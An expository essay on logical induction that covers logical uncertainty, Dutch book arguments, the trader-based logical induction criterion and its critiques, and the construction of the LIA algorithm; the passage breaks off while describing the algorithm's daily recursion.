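# Logical induction: how a bounded reasoner corrects its systematic errors, and what can be guaranteed in finite time

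## Uncertainty about facts that already follow from what is known

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to statements of mathematics and logic, and of revising them as a computation goes on. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined it in *Logical Induction* (2016) and gave an algorithm that carries it out. It deals with uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows, which ordinary probability theory does not allow for. For example, a person who knows the rules of arithmetic has, in a sense, everything she needs to settle whether some 200-digit number is prime. But she may have no idea whether it is, and she may have to bet on it before she can find out.

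### Coin tosses and digits of pi

A person can know exactly which program a computer is running without knowing what it will print. If the output depends on a coin toss she didn't see, she has to look at the coin to find out. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, she can work out the answer by thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, call uncertainty about the coin empirical and uncertainty about the digit logical. Uncertainty about a statement is logical when what she knows already determines whether the statement is true, but she hasn't had time to work it out. Most practical questions involve both kinds. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may lack both a measurement of the steel and the result of a long calculation.

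Probability theory works well for the coin, and she can use Bayes' theorem to revise her opinion when she gets evidence. But nobody can follow its laws for the digit. Suppose the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is true. Then it follows from arithmetic, and so does "if 1+1=2, then the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". By the laws of probability, whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so she must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1+1=2. If the sentence is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the sentence gets probability 0. Nearly everyone would give the sentence a probability of 10%, which violates the laws in either case.

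Good (1950) raised this difficulty in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, using the millionth digit of pi as his example. Someone who has not calculated the digit will naturally put the chance that it is a 7 at about 1/10, at least for betting. Good conceded that his own theory, like most others, forced him to reject that judgment.

His axioms show where the trouble enters. One of them, which he labels A4, gives the same probability to any two propositions that are logically equivalent. Now let E imply F. Then E is equivalent to "E and F", since F holds in every case where E does, and by A4

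P(E) = P(E and F).

By the multiplication rule, the right-hand side equals P(F) × P(E given F). The second factor is at most 1, so P(E) ≤ P(F). The step that uses A4 requires only that E and "E and F" be equivalent, whether or not anyone has noticed. Good warned that A4 is not entirely obvious when one interprets probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief.

Philosophers call the resulting demand logical omniscience. Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), states it as two conditions: every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two logically incompatible propositions holds is the sum of their probabilities. Together with the requirement that no probability is negative, these are the usual axioms of probability, so one cannot drop omniscience and keep the rest.

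### The Dutch book argument

A defender of the axioms might say that people don't obey them but should. The most famous argument that degrees of belief should obey the axioms, as Hájek describes it in *Dutch Book Arguments*, treats a degree of belief as a betting price. Someone who believes a sentence to degree 0.6 counts 60 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and she will buy or sell at that price. Suppose she gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain tomorrow. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that are each acceptable to her but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea around 1930 to argue that a rational person's probabilities must obey the axioms, because otherwise a bookmaker can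 offer her bets that she will accept and is sure to lose money on overall.

Eells stresses that the bookmaker needs no private information about the weather, only enough logic and mathematics to notice that the prices are incoherent. Anyone could notice this with rain and no rain, but the same requirement becomes absurd when the bets are on digits of pi. Suppose the reasoner prices the ticket on "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at 10 cents, and the bookmaker works out the digit. If it is a 7, he buys the ticket from her for 10 cents and collects a dollar. Otherwise, he sells her the ticket for 10 cents and never has to pay. She loses either way, and there was no logically possible circumstance in which she would have come out ahead on the bet he chose. To be safe, she would have to price the ticket at a dollar if the digit is a 7 and at zero if it is not.

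So a rule against every Dutch book requires a reasoner to know all the logical consequences of what it believes. The argument is sound in that the reasoner really does lose the money, but by its standard an unfinished calculation is the same kind of irrationality as the blunder about rain. Anyone who wants to keep the betting test has to limit the bookmaker somehow.

### Attempts to ask for less

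Good amended the axiom so that equivalent propositions must have equal probability only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. He thought that most of the theory would survive. A theorem gets probability 1 once the reasoner has proved it, and a set of beliefs found to lead to a contradiction is judged unreasonable *now*, whereas the old theory would have judged it unreasonable from the start. Good thought the change mattered in practice, because chess players and applied mathematicians rely on unproved claims that look very likely. Applied mathematicians, for example, routinely assume that a convergent sequence has come close to its limit because the last three terms computed are close together.

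The amended axiom permits the judgment of 1/10 for the millionth digit, but it also permits 99/100. Until the reasoner has seen a connection, the axiom does not determine which number she should choose. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that this choice was the question. We want to know how far a suspected pattern, or the success rate of similar claims, should change her opinion before she has a proof.

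*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) takes up the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. As Eells reports it, Hacking replaced logical possibility in the axioms with what he called personal possibility, where a sentence is possible for a person if she does not know it to be false. In his demanding sense of "know", someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know that the inference is valid, and still not know q, "simply because he has not thought of putting them together". Hacking also attached probabilities to sentences instead of propositions, because on the usual view two logically equivalent sentences express one proposition, which would leave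 the person nothing to discover.

He revised the betting test to match, so that the only bookmaker who counts is one who knows no more than the reasoner does, about logic as well as about the world. Eells thought this weakened the requirement far too much. If the reasoner has not noticed that her prices are incoherent, then no eligible bookmaker has noticed either, and she passes. The test then requires only that she not *know* she is incoherent, which a careless enough reasoner can easily satisfy.

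Daniel Garber had taken a different approach in 1983, in response to a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory explained it, yet the anomaly seems to support the theory. Probability theory has trouble accounting for this, because evidence that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber proposed that the support comes from discovering that the theory implies the anomaly, a discovery that a logically omniscient reasoner could never make. He therefore required omniscience only about logic built with "and", "or" and "not", and treated claims of the form "A implies B" as unanalysed units about which the reasoner may be unsure.

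Eells objected to where Garber drew the line between the logical truths a rational person must see and those she may miss. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every truth that depends on "and", "or" and "not" alone, including some long enough to fill a library, but she is free to doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F". Using a richer language would move the line without solving the problem. Eells thought the line should depend on how complex the logical facts themselves are, or that perhaps rationality should come in degrees according to where a person's line falls. He offered no measure of complexity and said that developing one was beyond the scope of his paper.

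Computer science does have such measures, and the logical induction work uses them to limit the bookmaker, rather than to grade facts as Eells suggested. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes its rule as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books, under which no efficient algorithm may exploit the reasoner's prices indefinitely. Unlike Hacking's bookmaker, such an algorithm may notice things that the reasoner has missed. The rule has to allow a single win, because for any one digit of pi there is a very fast betting strategy that has the answer written into it.

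It is debatable whether this is the right weakening, because there is no agreed account of good reasoning about unproved statements. Garrabrant and colleagues start from a list of seventeen criteria, many of which earlier writers had proposed. A reasoner should give about 10% to a late digit being a 7 if she has no efficient way to guess the digits. She should not be certain of anything without proof, and she should expect her later opinions on a hard problem to be better than her present ones. No computable method can meet all seventeen criteria. For instance, none can be logically consistent in the limit and also become certain of every true general law as it sees more instances. The 2016 algorithm was designed to meet only two of the criteria, that it is computable and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice, and ten others then follow as theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues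 count this as evidence that they have captured part of what good reasoning is, but they grant that one may doubt how well the algorithm meets a criterion when it does so only in the long run or with errors that shrink slowly.

### Ways of being wrong

Judging such claims requires a few measures of error, the most familiar of which is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about a fraction p of the statements to which it gives probability p are true. For example, of fifty statements it puts at 80%, about forty should be true. A forecaster is unreliable if the things it puts at 30% happen 80% of the time.

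Calibration is worth having, but a forecaster can achieve it easily even when its individual probabilities are poor. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about 100 hard conjectures, half of which are true, and gives each a probability of 80%, which is badly overconfident. To repair its record, it also gives 80% to 150 true sums such as 2+3=5. Of the 250 statements it has now rated at 80%, 50 + 150 = 200 are true, which is exactly 80%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but only because its overconfidence about the conjectures cancels its extreme underconfidence about the sums.

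The solution is to measure bias on a chosen subsequence of statements, as the average probability the forecaster gave them minus the fraction that are true. The bias is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 on the sums and 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 on the conjectures. The statements must be selected without knowing the answers. If a critic could select exactly those digits of pi that turn out to be 7s, even the sensible forecast of 10% would show a bias of −0.9, and again only an omniscient forecaster would show none. "Is this a short sum?" is a fair test because it takes no time to apply and the forecaster could have applied it too. A systematic error here means a gap between probabilities and truth that an efficient test can pick out repeatedly.

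A forecaster's regret is its total penalty minus a rival's. The penalty for each forecast is the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. On the same 250 statements, the forecaster above has a penalty of 0.04 for each of the 200 truths and 0.64 for each of the 50 falsehoods, for a total of 8 + 32 = 40. A rival that gives 100% to the sums and 50% to the conjectures has no penalty for the sums and 0.25 for each conjecture, for a total of 25. The regret against this rival is 15, or 0.06 per statement. Total regret can grow forever and still be acceptable, as long as the regret per statement shrinks towards zero.

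So far, "efficient" has had only a loose meaning. Computer scientists usually take it to mean polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the size of the problem. In logical induction the reasoner works day by day, and the size is the day number n. On day 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take the same machine some 40 trillion years. But polynomial time also includes impractical methods, such as one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which by day 2 already needs as many steps as the 2ⁿ method needs on day 100.

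Guarantees about error also differ in whether they specify when they hold. A finite-time guarantee gives an explicit bound. For example, if the bias on a given test is at most 1/√n after n predictions, it is at most 0.01 after 10,000 predictions. An asymptotic guarantee concerns only the limit, or all days after some unstated day. "The bias tends to zero" is true of a forecaster whose bias stays at 0.3 for a billion days and then vanishes. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that might output 0 or 1 on a given input. A reasoner could assign 100% probability to both "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" until it managed to run the program, then correct itself, and still count as logically consistent in the limit.

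They want more than that from a reasoner, and they prove more. But they say that their algorithm's good properties hold only in the limit, or asymptotically with poor bounds on how fast, and they call the result theoretically interesting but impractical. Good, Hacking and Eells were asking what one may fairly demand of a reasoner who cannot work everything out. None of their proposals addressed how long the reasoner may take, which matters once the demand is that efficient tests should stop finding the same fault. The remaining question is whether a reasoner with limited computation can be sure that it will not keep being fooled in the same way, and by when.

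## The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues turn the idea of a limited bookmaker into a definition by treating the reasoner as a market maker. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence of a formal language and has to buy or sell shares at that price. Betting strategies with limited computing time trade against it, while proofs slowly arrive and show which bets were good. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no such strategy can make unlimited money at limited risk. Each of these terms needs an exact definition, because a small mistake in the wording can make the criterion impossible to satisfy.

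### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. The list Pₙ gives every sentence a rational price between $0 and $1 for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. As in the Dutch book argument, the price stands for the reasoner's probability. "Computable" means that one program can calculate the price of any sentence on any day, however long it takes. The definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a market may charge 90 cents for a sentence and 90 cents for its negation.

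Suppose that on day 7 a sentence A costs 40 cents and a sentence B costs 30 cents, and someone buys three shares of A and sells two of B. She pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so she has spent 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues write the whole trade as

−0.60 + 3A − 2B,

where each letter stands for 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. With the market's own prices in place of the letters, the total is −0.60 + 1.20 − 0.60 = 0. Every trade comes to zero in this way, because the cash always equals the market price of the shares. A trader can gain only where the prices differ from the truth.

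The reasoner learns truths from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which a community of mathematicians submits machine-checked proofs.

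On most days the published theorems will not settle A or B, so the trade has no single worth, and the definition considers every way things could still turn out. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything in Dₙ true. While A and B are both open, there are plausible worlds of four kinds:

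| World | Worth of −0.60 + 3A − 2B |
|---|---|
| A true, B true | +$0.40 |
| A true, B false | +$2.40 |
| A false, B true | −$2.60 |
| A false, B false | −$0.60 |

If the deductive process publishes "if A then B" on day 9, worlds with A true and B false stop being plausible, and the best possible result drops from $2.40 to 40 cents. If it later publishes A as well, only the top row remains, and the trade's profit is fixed at 40 cents.

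A plausible world can be wrong about arithmetic. Until a proof is published, some plausible worlds make a given 200-digit number prime and others make it composite. The accounts use only the logic of "and", "or" and "not" because a program can check with a truth table whether finitely many truth values agree with the theorems published so far, but no program can check in general whether they agree with everything the axioms imply. Garber required his reasoner to be certain of all of this part of logic, but here it is used only to value the traders' shares. A market may break these rules on any given day, but it then risks losing money to a trader that exploits the violation.

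### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, …, one for each day. The strategy for day n lists finitely many sentences, with a formula for each that gives the number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling. The formula may use any price up to and including day n's, and may combine prices with rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. Formulas built from these operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the number of shares traded.

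For example, a strategy for day 5 might subtract the price of A from the price of "not not A", in dollars, then buy that many shares of A and sell the same number of shares of "not not A". If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 5 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payoffs cancel and the trader keeps a cent, whatever A means and whether or not it is true. If A had the higher price, the difference would be negative, and the trader would sell A and buy "not not A".

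A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula, and the time limit covers only writing it, before the prices are filled in. So a fast trader can use prices that took the market far longer to compute.

On each day n, a trader's trades so far have a total value in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken across all days, are bounded below but not above. This means that its possible gains have no limit, even though it never risks losing more than some fixed amount.

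Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader who buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent $9.50 and could still lose all of it, because "1+1=2" is false in some plausible worlds. Publishing the theorem rules out those worlds. On day 20 the trader has 20 shares that cost $10 and are worth $20, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. Its net worth never falls below −$9.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

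A trader can also do this with sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. The trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process has published "A or B", every plausible world makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stay where they are and the trader keeps buying, its gains have no limit. None of the shares will ever pay out, because neither A nor B will be proved, so a definition that counted only cash would not rule out these mistaken prices.

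### What each clause does

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove by explicit construction that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

The criterion considers only traders that run in polynomial time. A trader with unlimited time could work out each answer before betting on it, so a criterion that included such traders would demand omniscience, as the old ban on Dutch books did.

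The limit on losses rules out traders who merely gamble. Suppose that the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence A, and that its price is always 50 cents. After 1,000 days, a trader who buys one share every day is $500 ahead in the plausible worlds where A is true and $500 behind in those where A is false. Its possible gains and losses both grow without limit. If unlimited gains were enough for exploitation, this trader would exploit the market, and so would one who sold a share every day. At any other fixed price, at least one of them would still exploit it. The limit on losses can be any finite amount, whether one dollar or a million.

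A market fails the criterion only if some trader can make unlimited gains from it, so it does not fail because of losses it could not have avoided, such as those to a trader with one digit of pi written into it. A market can lose any finite amount to any trader and still satisfy the criterion, so no finite run of bad prices can by itself make it fail.

### A sentence about its own price

Traders must respond continuously to prices, because otherwise sentences about the market itself could leave some markets with no stable prices. For example, using a method due to Gödel, one can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when its own price in a given market on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is 30 cents, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 70 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells a share gains 60 cents.

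A trader might buy one share if the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. A market maker who wants to avoid losing money looks for a price at which the trader places no order, but none exists because the trader switches from buying at 49.99 cents to selling at 50 cents. The trader makes at least 50 cents a day at any price.

The strategy has a jump at 50 cents, which the definition of a trader forbids. A permitted trader can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. For instance, it might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and in between order (0.50 − price)/0.01 shares. At 49.5 cents it buys half a share, and at 50.5 cents it sells half a share. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing, so that price is stable. Any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another has a stable price between them, because a continuous quantity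 cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. A steeper slope only narrows the range of prices in which the order changes. An early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues describes continuity as giving traders access to the prices with only finite precision.

A stable price for one trader does not make the market a logical inductor. The sentence is true only if its price is below 50 cents, so at exactly 50 cents it is false. If the market charged 50 cents for such a sentence every day, a trader could gain 50 cents a day by selling one share. If it charged 49.99 cents every day, each sentence would be true, and a trader could gain slightly more by buying one share. A logical inductor therefore has to move its price between the two sides of 50 cents without a pattern that an efficient trader could predict.

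Suppose that for each day n there is a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below some threshold p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sentence's price on day n tends to p as n grows. If the threshold is 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents, and the fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. They imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. Becoming confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to doubt it, and becoming confident that it is false gives you a reason to believe it. Your probability therefore ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

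The same sentences show that traders must have some time limit. With enough time, a trader can run the market's program to find today's price, then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share. This order is a constant function of the market's prices, so it is continuous. If the trader waits for each bet to settle before making the next, it never has more than a dollar at risk and gains at least 50 cents on each bet. So for every computable market, some computable trader can exploit it. A logical inductor for arithmetic also cannot run in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time trader could then exploit it in this way.

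Requiring continuity restricts the traders little elsewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues often explain a theorem using a trader whose strategy has a jump, then replace the jump with a slope in the full proof. They also mention a variant in which traders draw random truth values for sentences instead of seeing prices. Each sentence comes out true with probability equal to its price, and the market must avoid exploitation with probability 1.

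### Is every exploited market at fault?

The case for the criterion rests on a short informal argument. Suppose a fast method can spot some pattern in logic, but the market's prices never come to reflect it. An efficient trader could then use the method to make unlimited money from those prices. No efficient trader can do that to a logical inductor, so its prices must come to reflect the pattern. The argument is persuasive, and many of the proofs in the 2016 paper construct such a trader for a particular kind of pattern. But it shows only that a market with this sort of fault will fail the criterion, and leaves open whether every market that fails has a fault.

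The criterion gives a trader credit for gains in any plausible world, however unlikely, and this is the doubtful part. Suppose the price of some sentence A falls towards zero although the axioms never refute A. A trader can buy one share when the price reaches 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. As long as nobody refutes A, some plausible world makes A true, and in that world the trader's worth also grows without limit. So the trader exploits the market even if A is false. Garrabrant and colleagues use this trader to prove that a logical inductor never becomes certain that an unrefuted sentence is false. That result seems right, since the reasoner has no proof that the sentence is false.

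But under the same rule, a trader can also exploit a market whose prices are all correct. Suppose a market prices every true sentence of arithmetic at $1 and every false one at $0 from the first day. On day n, a trader picks a false sum more than n characters long and takes n shares of it for free. The sum is too long to appear in any proof of n characters, so the standard deductive process cannot have refuted it yet. It is therefore still true in some plausible world, where those shares are worth n dollars. The trader never risks any money and its possible gains have no limit, so it counts as exploiting the market.

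The trader in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018), by the pseudonymous forum author Diffractor, avoids the objection that those gains are only temporary because each sum will eventually be refuted. The argument uses sentences that the axioms never settle, arranged in a binary tree with 2ᵐ sentences on level m. The axioms prove that exactly one sentence on each level is true, but never determine which one. Each sentence on level m can be read as a statement about the first m digits of an unknown string of 0s and 1s.

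Suppose a market's prices never change. If they are incoherent, a trader can profit from the incoherence every day. If they are coherent, the prices on each level of the tree must add up to $1, so on level m at least one sentence costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars. Diffractor's trader goes through the tree one sentence a day. Each day it sells what it bought the day before, at the same price, and spends a dollar on the next sentence. When it reaches the cheapest sentence on level 10, the dollar buys at least 1,024 shares. In a plausible world where that sentence is true, the trader is at least $1,023 ahead. It never has more than a dollar at risk, and its possible gains grow without limit as it reaches deeper levels, so it exploits the market.

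The gains can all come from a single world. If one starts at the top of the tree and always follows the branch with the lower price, the price at least halves at every step. In the world where all the sentences along that path are true, the trader's worth keeps reaching new highs forever.

No constant price list can satisfy the criterion. A logical inductor's prices converge, but even the limiting prices would fail if used from the start. Over Peano arithmetic these limiting prices are not computable, so strictly speaking they don't form a market. The result still applies to them, because Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation for any sequence of valuations, computable or not. A logical inductor avoids exploitation by Diffractor's trader only because its prices are still moving, so a trader who buys a share today may have to sell it for less tomorrow.

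Diffractor built the example's tree from statements about whether arithmetic and various extensions of it are consistent. A commenter on the post pointed out that some combinations of these statements contradict each other, so the branches they describe are impossible. The commenter suggested a tree of self-referential sentences instead, and the argument works with that change.

Diffractor concluded that the criterion seems too strong, and that it restricts "the dance of the traders as they approach the limit" where one might have expected a condition on the limit itself. On this view the criterion makes two demands, and only the second causes trouble. The first is that no trader should be able to gain in every possible world, which is close to the old ban on Dutch books. The second is that the market should never price a sentence so low that a trader could make a fortune in some possible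 world by buying it. Diffractor suggested two ways to relax the second demand. One could ignore a trader's unlimited gains unless they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The path through the cheapest branches has no finite description, and perhaps it is unreasonable to ask for protection in a world that nobody can specify. Alternatively, one could require the trader's worth to tend to infinity, which would exclude Diffractor's trader because it is usually a dollar down even in its best world, with occasional enormous peaks.

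The same commenter doubted that the change about tending to infinity would help. A trader could look for an endless series of sentences such that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, and buy one share of each conjunction. It would spend at most a dollar in total. If all the sentences are true, the shares keep their value and their total worth grows every day. The commenter only sketched this argument, but it suggests that constant prices would fail this weaker test too.

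Abram Demski, whose earlier framework for assigning probabilities to sentences is used in the 2016 paper, gave a different kind of reply in a 2021 forum discussion. He found Diffractor's result puzzling but far from damning. He described unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that some constant price lists can meet. As he recalled the theorem, the two criteria differ only for a market designed for one particular deductive process. If a method that takes in published theorems day by day and produces prices from them meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original one for every deductive process.

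A constant price list can do well only if someone already knew what the deductive process would publish and chose the prices to suit. With a different set of axioms, the same prices would stay in place even as new theorems proved them wrong. Demski called this kind of success foreknowledge rather than induction, and thought the paper should have defined its criterion for methods. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct would meet such a criterion, because it works for any deductive process.

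If the theorem is right, the excess strictness that Diffractor found does no harm to anyone looking for a general method of reasoning. But Demski cited the theorem from memory, warned that it might need further technical assumptions, and later told a reader that he had not written up the proof. Diffractor's result has a short argument that anyone can check. Even if Demski's reply succeeds, perfect prices can still fail the criterion as it stands.

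### Why polynomial time?

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework is not tied to polynomial time. They chose it for convenience, partly because a polynomial-time method that calls another one a polynomial number of times is usually still polynomial. If the criterion only required traders that run in n² steps to fail to exploit the market, the market would be easier to compute but would miss more patterns. A more generous limit would let it catch more patterns but make it take longer to compute. The idea of good reasoning doesn't seem to single out any of these limits.

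The choice does affect what a logical inductor ends up believing. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows this by averaging the prices of two markets, Slow and Fast, which are both logical inductors over the same deductive process. Slow is built to withstand traders with enough time to compute Fast's prices. The example uses sentences that are true exactly when Fast's own price for them is below 50 cents on a given day. Fast's prices for these sentences tend to 50 cents, while Slow's tend to $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. The average price is therefore close to 75 cents when a sentence is true and close to 25 cents when it is false. A simple trader can buy near 75 cents, sell near 25 cents, wait for the sentence to settle and repeat, gaining about 25 cents each time.

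So two markets can both meet the criterion while their average fails it. It seems fair that the average fails, because anyone could tell the right answers from its prices, and a reasoner that kept assigning 75% to sentences that were always true would be making a systematic error. But both original markets pass, although Slow gets nearly all of these sentences right and Fast does no better than a coin toss. The criterion sets a minimum standard that depends on how much time the traders have.

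*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* gives a reason to think that the choice matters less than this suggests. A logical inductor that withstands polynomial-time traders contains a market that withstands exponential-time traders. The new market's prices on days 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the original's prices on days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and in general its day n is the original's day 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The deductive process is sampled on the same days. The new market withstands exponential-time traders because a trader that takes exponential time in n takes only polynomial time in the original day number. If such a trader could exploit the new market, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original by copying it on the chosen days and doing nothing on the others.

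The converse fails, because the prices between the chosen days could be anything and might never settle. Still, a market that meets the criterion for polynomial time contains one that meets it for exponential time, though the chosen days are far apart. The fifth is day 4,294,967,296, and the sixth is a day whose number has twenty digits.

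## How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm, LIA, that produces one. LIA has to set prices that none of the infinitely many efficient traders can exploit. It combines these traders into one large trader, which makes unlimited money if any of them does, and then chooses prices that leave the large trader almost nothing to gain. It does this with three subroutines, MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

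### Prices that beat a known trader

MarketMaker takes a trader's strategy for day n and returns prices for that day. The strategy is a formula that gives the trader's order at every possible list of prices, so MarketMaker can calculate what the trader would do before it settles on a price. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that adjusts a trial price V for a sentence according to T, the number of shares of it that the trader would order at the trial prices. The new price is

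max(0, min(1, V + T)).

The price goes up if the trader buys and down if it sells, but never leaves the range from $0 to $1. Adding a price to a number of shares makes no economic sense, and the paper calls it odd. What matters is the list of prices that the map leaves unchanged, which is called a fixed point. There, each sentence falls under one of three cases:

- The trader orders nothing, so it gains nothing.
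- The trader buys, and the price is already $1. A share can never be worth more than that.
- The trader sells, and the price is already $0. It receives nothing for a share that may cost it a dollar.

So the trader can't gain at a fixed point, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The second case is needed for a trader that orders one share at any price. Its order is never zero, but the map pushes the price up to $1, where the purchase can't make a profit.

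Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such a point exists. It applies to any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions. If the strategy mentions k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and the map is continuous because the definition of a trader requires continuous strategies.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly may not reach it. Suppose a trader's order for A is the price of B minus 0.3, and its order for B is 0.6 minus the price of A. The only fixed point has A at 60 cents and B at 30 cents. Starting from 70 and 30 cents, the map gives 70 and 20, then 60 and 10, then 40 and 10. The prices circle the fixed point and move further from it at each of these steps.

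MarketMaker therefore uses brute force, trying finite lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. The search always ends, because the trader gains nothing at the fixed point and no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars at rational prices close enough to it. Some tolerance is necessary because the fixed point may be irrational. For example, if a trader orders 1/2 − P² shares at price P, the only fixed point is 1/√2, or about 70.71 cents. If the search tries fractions in order of their denominators, it stops at 2/3 on day 5, when the tolerance is about 3 cents, and at 12/17 on day 10, when it is about a tenth of a cent.

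The tolerances of $1/2, $1/4, $1/8 and so on add up to $1, so a trader that trades against MarketMaker every day never gains more than $1 in total. This holds in every world, including those that break the rules of logic, so MarketMaker can set prices without using the published theorems.

### Keeping each trader within a budget

Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose. Without these limits, adding the traders' orders together would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains.

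It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. In any plausible world, the money the trader has left is b plus its worth so far in that world. Budgeter multiplies the day's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, today's loss / money left).

Suppose the budget is $2. In one plausible world the trader is already $1.50 down, and today's order would lose another $1. It has only 50 cents left to cover that loss, so the formula gives 1/2. In another plausible world the trader is $3 up, and today's order would lose $2. It has $5 to cover that, so the formula gives 1. Budgeter uses the smaller value and halves the whole order.

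Today's loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker hasn't set yet, so the budgeted order must be a formula that varies continuously with prices. The operation 1/max(1, x), included in the definition of a trader, makes it possible to write this formula.

Budgeter also stops traders that have run out of money. If the original trader was down by b dollars or more on any earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day, the budgeted copy orders nothing. So the copy matches the original until the day the original would use up its budget. On that day the copy makes as much of the trade as it can afford, and then it stops trading for good, even if a later theorem rules out the world in which it went broke.

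So a copy with a $4 budget may drop out just before its original starts to win. But a trader that exploits the market has, by definition, a limit on its losses. If that limit is less than $5, the copy with a $5 budget never drops out and makes the same unlimited gains as the original.

### One trader made of all the others

TradingFirm needs a list of all the efficient traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard workaround of listing every pair of a program and a polynomial f, and running the program for at most f(n) steps on day n. If the program outputs a valid strategy in that time, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and only efficient traders.

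On day n the firm uses the first n traders on the list, so trader k joins on day k. The firm includes a copy of each trader for every budget of 1, 2, 3, … dollars, and multiplies the order of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Its own order is the sum

Σ 2^(−k−b) × (trader k's order with budget b), over all k ≤ n and b ≥ 1.

The sum runs over infinitely many budgets, but a program can still compute it. The program uses the formulas in a trader's strategies to calculate a number C that is larger than any amount the trader could have lost so far. All copies with budgets above C place the same order as the original, so the program can replace them with a single order of weight 2^(−k−C).

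The weights keep the firm's own losses small. The copies of trader k can lose at most

2^(−k) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 2^(−k) × 2

dollars between them, and adding this up over all k gives $2. So the firm is never more than $2 down in any plausible world, however badly its traders do.

### The recursion and the proof

LIA runs TradingFirm and MarketMaker in turn. Each day, TradingFirm takes the prices of all earlier days and writes out the firm's strategy. MarketMaker takes that strategy and the same earlier prices, and returns the prices for the day:

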